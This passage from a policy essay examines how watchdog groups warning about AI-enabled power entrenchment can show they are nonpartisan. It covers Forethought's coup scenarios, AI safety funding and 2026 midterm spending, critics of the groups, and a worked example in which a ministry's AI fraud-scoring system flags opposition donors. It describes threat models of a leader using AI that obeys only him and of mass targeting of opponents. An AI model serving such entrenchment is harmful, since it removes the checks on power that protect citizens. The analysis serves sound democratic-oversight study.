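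If a group has looked into a possible threat and says nothing, its silence is evidence against the threat, provided the group felt free to speak. In the example, silence lowers the estimated chance of a threat to 3 percent if the group is even-handed and to 4 percent if it is partisan. Even the partisan group's silence is informative, because that group objects to most things and did not object this time. In Hungary, some local groups avoided certain subjects under pressure, and a citizen who did not know about the pressure might have taken their silence as reassurance.

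### What would show an even standard

People have to judge from a group's actions whether it holds all sides to the same standard. By Bayes' rule, an action is evidence that it does if an even-handed group would be more likely than a partisan one to take it.

The citizen in the earlier example thinks a group is equally likely to be even-handed or partisan. Now the party that the group's staff and donors favor does something as serious as the abuses the group has criticized in the government. She thinks an even-handed group would object 90 percent of the time and a partisan one 10 percent of the time. If the group objects, she should be 90 percent sure that it is even-handed, and its next warning about the government should raise her estimate of the chance of a threat to 59 percent, instead of the 37 percent it would reach if she were still evenly split about the group. If the group keeps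 quiet, she should be only 10 percent sure that it is even-handed, and its next warning should raise her estimate to 27 percent.

A group's criticism of an ally is weaker evidence of even-handedness if a partisan group might have made it too. If the listener thinks a partisan group would have objected 60 percent of the time, the objection makes her only 60 percent sure that the group is even-handed, and its next warning raises her estimate of the chance of a threat to 40 percent. Criticism is weak evidence when the matter is trivial, when the ally is already in disgrace, or when the group complains that its allies aren't going far enough, as Polish judges' associations did under Tusk. A partisan group that wants to look neutral will choose these occasions to object. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee's criticism of Magyar over migration was stronger evidence because the cause was unpopular.

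A costly signal, such as criticizing an ally, works only on people who hear about it, and a group may wait years for its allies to do something wrong. It can act sooner by publishing its standard and its rule for choosing cases before anyone knows who will win an election, so that it can't adjust either to suit the winner. It would also need to publish the cases in which it found nothing wrong, because otherwise outsiders can't tell whether it cleared a reform or never examined it.

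## What the record offers groups that warn about AI

Groups that warn about AI can still publish their standards before anyone knows which party those standards will embarrass, because most of what they warn about has not happened yet. But they already have determined opponents, and some of their allies spend heavily on elections.

### How AI could help an incumbent stay in power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by the research organization Forethought, sets out the warning in detail. It deals mostly with outright seizures of power, including by heads of AI companies or by generals who command robots, but it also discusses elected leaders who gradually remove the checks on their power.

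Governments rarely use many of their legal powers because they don't have enough staff. A tax office might have the right to audit everyone but only enough inspectors to audit one person in a hundred. If AI could do the inspectors' work cheaply, the office could audit everyone, or just the people who had given money to the opposition. The government wouldn't need a new law to do this, so a watchdog group would have no bill to oppose.

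AI could also replace people who might refuse an order. A leader who wants to do something illegal now depends on officials and soldiers, who can delay, say no or tell a journalist. An AI system that obeyed only the leader would do none of these things. Forethought is especially worried about such replacement in bodies that restrain the executive, such as electoral commissions. A leader with sole access to the best systems could also use them to find legal loopholes and to tailor propaganda to different voters.

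Forethought recommends that government AI should follow the law and not advance partisan interests, and that AI companies should write these rules into their government contracts. It argues that even powerful leaders have reason to agree to this now, while nobody knows who will be in office when the technology arrives. This gives warnings about AI an advantage over warnings about courts, which usually begin with one government's bill.

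In April 2025 Forethought said these dangers depended on AI far more capable than what existed then. AI has improved quickly since, and flagging people for investigation never required the most advanced systems. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) compares six AI systems already in use in countries ranging from the United States to China, and finds that those in democracies also have features that enable authoritarian control. Executive authorities, particularly in security and the military, often ran centralized systems without formal oversight. When several organizations shared a system, it was hard to hold any of them responsible. An incumbent could exploit these gaps, but their existence does not show that any has kept power this way.

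### Who gives the warning and who pays for it

Research institutes such as Forethought supply much of the analysis. Established democracy groups can connect it to work they already do. Protect Democracy, for example, employs technologists as well as lawyers. Campaign groups such as Encode and The Midas Project press for AI regulation and criticize AI companies. They mostly campaign about dangers of AI other than entrenchment, but doubts about their motives could affect how people receive warnings about entrenchment from others.

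Some of the money for AI safety comes from organizations linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reason to do the most good. They have funded this work for years, according to Scribner (2026) in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*. One of them, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), reportedly gave $30 million to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in 2017. Coefficient Giving has close ties to many top executives at AI companies, especially Anthropic, the maker of Claude, according to Curi (2026) in *AI safety money floods into political races*.

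These ties create a problem that the Hungarian watchdogs did not have, because their foreign donors sold nothing that the groups' campaigns could affect. If a safety group supports a law that would burden Anthropic's competitors more than Anthropic, people can reasonably ask whether the group's donors stand to gain.

In 2025, during its lawsuit with Elon Musk, OpenAI sent subpoenas asking about funding to Encode, The Midas Project and other small groups, several of which had criticized its plan to become a for-profit business. In The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*, OpenAI executive Jason Kwon defended the subpoenas, saying that Encode had sided with Musk early on and that the company wanted to uncover conflicts of interest or ties to competitors. Ann O'Leary, a lawyer and OpenAI representative, accused the groups of dodging questions about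 their funders, according to a separate article in The Decoder.

A company has a fair reason to ask whether a rival is paying its supposedly independent critics, but OpenAI asked for much more. Nathan Calvin of Encode, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #15*, says Musk does not fund the group and has never spoken to it. Calvin also says a sheriff's deputy came to his home to demand his private messages with California legislators, who were debating an AI bill that Encode supported. The Midas Project's founder says OpenAI demanded that group's communications with journalists too. OpenAI's Kwon replied that sending a deputy was standard procedure and that the company had not opposed the bill. Even so, OpenAI did not need a group's messages to legislators to learn who funded it. Such demands can hurt a small group even if it has nothing to hide. Legal costs helped end Stanford's part in the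 Election Integrity Partnership.

### Money in the 2026 midterms

Two networks of super PACs fought over AI regulation in the midterms. Super PACs are committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. Each network has one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 races for Congress.

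*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic gave millions to a non-profit associated with the network, on condition that it not spend the money on elections. The condition matters legally, but voters are unlikely to notice it, just as they are unlikely to distinguish States United from its electoral arm.

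The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million for or against Alex Bores, a New York Democrat who had co-written a state AI safety law. Bores lost to a Democrat who had also campaigned on AI safety, so his defeat is weak evidence of what voters thought of the issue.

Curi reports that AI safety groups and individual donors spent $48 million on candidates of both parties, though this figure may overlap with the other totals. One donor, the investor Jacob Eliosoff, gave to Democrats and Republicans who seemed willing to take AI risks seriously. He said he wanted politicians to be able to speak without fear of a wealthy opponent.

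Guardrails Alliance, a safety group with support from tech workers, raised $11.7 million for its super PAC and its 501(c)(4). Its director, Shaunna Thomas, said that Republican leaders and the Trump administration were at odds with most Americans on AI, and that Democrats should step in "boldly." But the group also opposed some Democrats, and others in the party complained that this could help elect Republicans less willing to regulate AI. This is reasonable evidence that the group cares more about AI than about party, though a Republican who heard only Thomas's advice to Democrats would probably think otherwise.

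After the election, Public First described the results as "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts." But Democrats won both houses that night, and most of the Republicans whom either network had backed in close races lost. The national swing is a simpler explanation for those losses than AI policy.

Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) applied the same test to both camps. It counted more than $180 million in gifts from OpenAI, Anthropic and a few wealthy individuals to super PACs and groups that don't disclose their donors. It treated all of the gifts as an industry's attempt to buy influence over its own regulation, even though Anthropic asked for stricter rules. That gives people who distrust Anthropic a reason to take the center seriously.

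### What voters think of AI

Concern about AI is common in both parties, though higher among Democrats. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September survey of 2,140 American adults in which 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans said AI was developing too quickly. Similar shares of both parties wanted the government to make human control of AI a high priority. Thirty-nine percent of adults trusted neither party to handle AI well, more than trusted either one.

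Fewer than half of Republicans expressed concern when the question was worded more strongly. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 29 percent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 45 percent of independents and 53 percent of Democrats.

Party gaps of 22 and 24 points are much smaller than the 53-point gap between Civic Platform and PiS voters over Poland's KOD, so a group that warns about AI may still find Republicans willing to listen. But these polls covered AI in general, not an incumbent using it to stay in power. They also didn't measure trust in Encode or Forethought, so those groups' nonpartisan standing is unknown.

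### The critics' case

Criticism of AI safety groups grew much louder in September 2026. On 8 September Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic in a warning about AI that spread very widely, and leaders of several AI companies then supported ways to slow development. Gold (2026) reported in *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* that the administration responded by casting effective altruists as the enemy. A Defense Department account posted "Americanism, not effective altruism." David Sacks, a Trump adviser, said groups linked to the movement belonged to a "Doomer Industrial Complex" whose rules could make the United States less competitive. Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax.

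According to *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026), a Trump political adviser also wrote a memo, which circulated in the White House, accusing effective altruists of putting "foreigners over citizens" and "shrimp over families," the latter a reference to the movement's interest in animal welfare. Other governments have made similar charges against watchdog groups, accusing them of serving foreign interests and being an out-of-touch elite. The memo also called the movement's ties to Anthropic's leaders "The Anthropic knot." Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, both say they are not effective altruists.

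The critics have a better case than the line about shrimp suggests. Some donors and professional networks connect the research, the campaigns, the election spending and a company that sells AI. That company may sincerely believe AI is dangerous and still gain from rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow. If the United States slows down and China does not, Americans could be less safe. Nobody can check a prediction of catastrophe in time to hold the forecaster to account.

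Supporters of an elected president could also object to the warning about entrenchment itself. Forethought sees an official's ability to refuse orders as a protection, but a voter may see unelected officials blocking the policies she voted for. Jarosław Kaczyński made a similar complaint about Polish judges. Forethought's rule that AI should follow the law answers part of this objection, because a system that refuses only illegal orders would not obstruct an elected government's lawful program. But officials sometimes refuse legal orders that are wrong, and people will disagree about whether an AI system should do the same.

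Tyler Johnston, who founded The Midas Project and so has a stake in the dispute, replied to the critics in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (2026). He collected more than 10,000 posts on X and sorted posts from dozens of accounts into nine lines of attack. All nine surged after Coxon resigned, and he traced much of the activity to accounts with ties to the AI industry, its political groups and the White House. But Johnston chose the search terms, and an argument can be sound even if the people spreading it have a stake in it. He concedes that well-funded safety groups deserve skepticism too.

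*How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reports the view that the administration is trying to distract people from growing public concern about AI. Some of the hostility comes from outside the administration. A Democratic donor with money in an AI company told Curi and Caputo that effective altruists' beliefs were "crazy," and Johnston found people on the left who dismiss warnings about AI as industry hype.

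### A ministry buys a scoring system

Suppose Party A governs a country and Party B is the main opposition. Seven months before an election, A's interior minister buys an AI system that combines tax, benefit and travel records and gives every adult a score. Officials will investigate the people with the highest scores. The minister says the system is meant to catch fraud. A small watchdog group with lawyers and two engineers learns of the purchase from a public procurement notice.

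The group is in a good position because a year earlier it published five questions that it would ask about any such system:

- Does a law authorize it?
- Does someone outside the ministry audit it?
- Must an official give reasons before opening an investigation?
- Can people eventually learn that the system flagged them, and appeal?
- Does the contract forbid the use of party membership, political donations or close substitutes for them?

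Before publishing, the group showed a draft to former ministers from both parties. A's former minister objected that no fraud investigator could warn suspects immediately, so the group added the word "eventually." Supporters of A may still dislike the result, but they will find it harder to say that the group invented the standard to target their party.

The evidence for publishing a standard first is suggestive but weak. Mazepus's Polish respondents could judge a clearly explained reform without knowing whose it was. But no experiment has tested whether an earlier standard makes a later accusation more believable. The main support is the Bayesian argument that a partisan group would be less willing to commit to a standard in advance.

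#### Testing the other party's system

B governs the capital, where the city council bought software from the same company to look for housing fraud. The group asks its five questions about both systems and publishes the answers together. The ministry fails four of the questions and the city fails two. The group reports these results without searching for two more failings in the city to make the report look balanced.

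The Movement for Quality Government's petitions against Aryeh Deri under Rabin and Netanyahu, and the ACLU's defense of the National Rifle Association, show that a group can apply one rule to both sides even when doing so really harms its allies. This is good evidence of even-handedness, but there is much less evidence that the other side's voters notice. The group should therefore take the city's results to news outlets that A's supporters read, rather than rely on them to find the comparison on page 40 of a report.

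#### Money, and whether to campaign

The group gets a third of its income from a foundation whose main donor owns shares in an AI company. That company had bid for the ministry's contract and lost. The group says so on the first page of its report.

Disclosure probably won't win over A's voters. Hungary's Sovereignty Protection Office presented groups' published accounts as scandals, and in Efrat and Yair's Israeli experiment, foreign money mattered far less than a group's perceived ideology. The experiment did not test money from people with a commercial interest in the result, which may matter more. The reason to disclose is that an opponent would otherwise reveal the connection, and the stories about KOD's invoices and Akcja Demokracja's help with election videos suggest how damaging that could be. Neither case shows what effect disclosing first would have had, so the evidence for disclosure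 is only moderate.

The group could go further and refuse money from anyone with a large stake in a company that sells AI to governments. This would answer the criticism better, but the group might lose a third of its staff. As the Guatemalan health group found, refusing one source of money can mean depending entirely on another, so the group would also need to know who could replace the donor.

A board member then suggests creating an electoral arm to campaign against legislators who defend the system, but the group decides not to. This choice has the best experimental support, because *Nature*'s endorsement of Biden greatly reduced Trump supporters' trust in the journal in Zhang's large, randomized experiment. But *Nature* endorsed him directly, and nobody has tested whether a separate affiliate with a different name and staff would do less damage.

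Legislators may ignore a watchdog that stays out of elections, because it can't threaten their seats, and its absence won't keep the industry's super PACs out. Another organization could do the campaigning, but if the two share directors, donors or a name, A's voters will have good reason to treat them as one.

#### The speaker and the evidence

The group chooses a retired tax inspector who has belonged to Party A for thirty years, rather than one of its engineers, to explain the findings on television. An engineer sits beside him to answer technical questions. Clayton and Willer's experiment on the 2020 election supports using a speaker from the audience's own party, although it tested reassurance, not an accusation. The British experiment on criticism from legislators with something to lose is a closer match. Together, the two experiments give moderately strong support for choosing the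 inspector. His advantage may disappear if he runs for parliament with Party B next year.

A source inside the ministry then gives the group the list of people the system has flagged. The engineers compare it with public records of political donations and find that the system flagged 6.2 percent of B's donors and 2.7 percent of A's. The gap looks like proof that the minister is targeting the opposition, but before anyone calls a journalist, the engineers separate the donors by type of work.

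| | A's donors | B's donors |
|---|---|---|
| Self-employed people flagged | 9% | 9% |
| Employees flagged | 2% | 2% |
| Share of donors who are self-employed | 10% | 60% |
| All donors flagged | 2.7% | 6.2% |

The system flagged both parties' donors at the same rate within each type of work. The whole gap arose because more of B's donors were self-employed, and self-employed people may have more opportunities to hide income. Part of the party gap in Zuckerberg's election grants arose in a similar way.

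The minister may still be guilty. If he knew that B's donors were mostly self-employed, he could have told the company to give self-employment extra weight. The table is consistent with both an honest fraud model and one designed to catch the opposition. The ministry's instructions to the company might show which it is, and so might a comparison with the fraud that inspectors find. The group publishes the table with both explanations and asks for an independent audit before the election. It withholds the list, which could ruin innocent people and expose the source.

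The evidence for this caution comes more from cases and models than from experiments. The six Hungarian groups' restrained report on the 2026 election closely matched the findings of international observers. In Li and colleagues' model, false accusations can remove an honest government's reason to do its job well. But in Gulotty and Luo's model, caution alone won't make people trust a group they already suspect. Asking for a specific audit also seems better than warning about authoritarianism in general, since the general warnings in the Hungarian experiment did not change support for a particular bill.

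#### After the election

B wins. The new interior minister keeps the system and says people can trust it now that honest officials are in charge. Within a month, the group publishes new answers to its five questions. The ministry has appointed an outside auditor but still fails on three of the five.

The Helsinki groups in Hungary and Poland both criticized new governments within weeks of a change of power. Such criticism is the strongest real-world evidence that a group judges both sides alike, but no survey has shown that it changed the losing side's opinion of the group. The benefit may come years later, when the losing side returns to power and the group can show what it said about their opponents.

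The new minister also offers the group's director a job supervising government AI. She may be the best person for it, as Adam Bodnar arguably was for the Polish justice ministry. But her former colleagues would then have to assess her decisions. A rule that directors must wait two years before taking political office would help, though the experience of the four countries doesn't show how long a wait is enough.

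If A had won and never used the list against its opponents, the group should have said so too. It could add that its publicity might have deterred the minister, as long as it admitted he might never have planned any abuse.

### Where the comparison fails

The Hungarian watchdogs could usually point to a law that parliament had passed or a person the state had harmed. Forethought's most serious scenarios lie in the future, so many listeners will at first think them unlikely and may remain doubtful even when a trusted group warns them. Groups can partly overcome this by making smaller predictions that people can check soon, such as that a ministry will start using an AI system before anyone has audited it. Correct predictions would show that the group understands how governments buy AI, but not that a coup is likely.

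The best test of a group's nonpartisan standing is how it behaves after power changes hands. If an incumbent uses AI to make itself impossible to remove, it also prevents that test, because voters will never see how the group would have treated the other party in power. Groups that fear this have to earn trust earlier, through how they treat cities, regions and legislatures that different parties already control.

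The evidence is also much harder for the public to see. Anyone can read a law that dismisses judges, and DE Action Community's volunteers could film people near a polling station, but the public can't observe a score inside a ministry's computer. The company may call the details a trade secret and the government may classify them, so voters have to rely on a few engineers whose work they can't check. Groups could let experts whom the governing party's supporters trust examine the same files, but outsiders may not be lawfully allowed to see any files on military or intelligence systems.

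A group that warns about AI has to be even-handed between companies as well as between parties. An AI company may sell a system to the government, employ the people who best understand it, fund the groups that criticize it and try to influence the election. Forethought also names the leaders of AI companies among those most likely to attempt a coup. A group that examines OpenAI's government contracts but ignores Anthropic's could fairly be accused of bias, even if it treats Democrats and Republicans identically.

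Company employees are also difficult to use as messengers who speak against their own interest. Someone like Coxon, who leaves a well-paid job to warn about the industry, seems to have little to gain. But when a company itself warns about AI, some listeners hear an admission that could drive away customers, while others hear an advertisement for its product's power or a request for rules that would hurt competitors. The Republicans who accepted Biden's victory were easier to interpret because everyone knew their party had lost.

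Groups that warn about AI have had less time to show how they behave. The Polish Helsinki Foundation and the ACLU have records going back decades, while Forethought published its warning in 2025 and Public First is about a year old. A group with a short record has fewer old quarrels for opponents to bring up, but also fewer examples that supporters can use to defend it. A new group could work with an older watchdog, as DE did when TASZ helped develop its training. It would gain the older group's experience, but some of that group's opponents would probably oppose it too.
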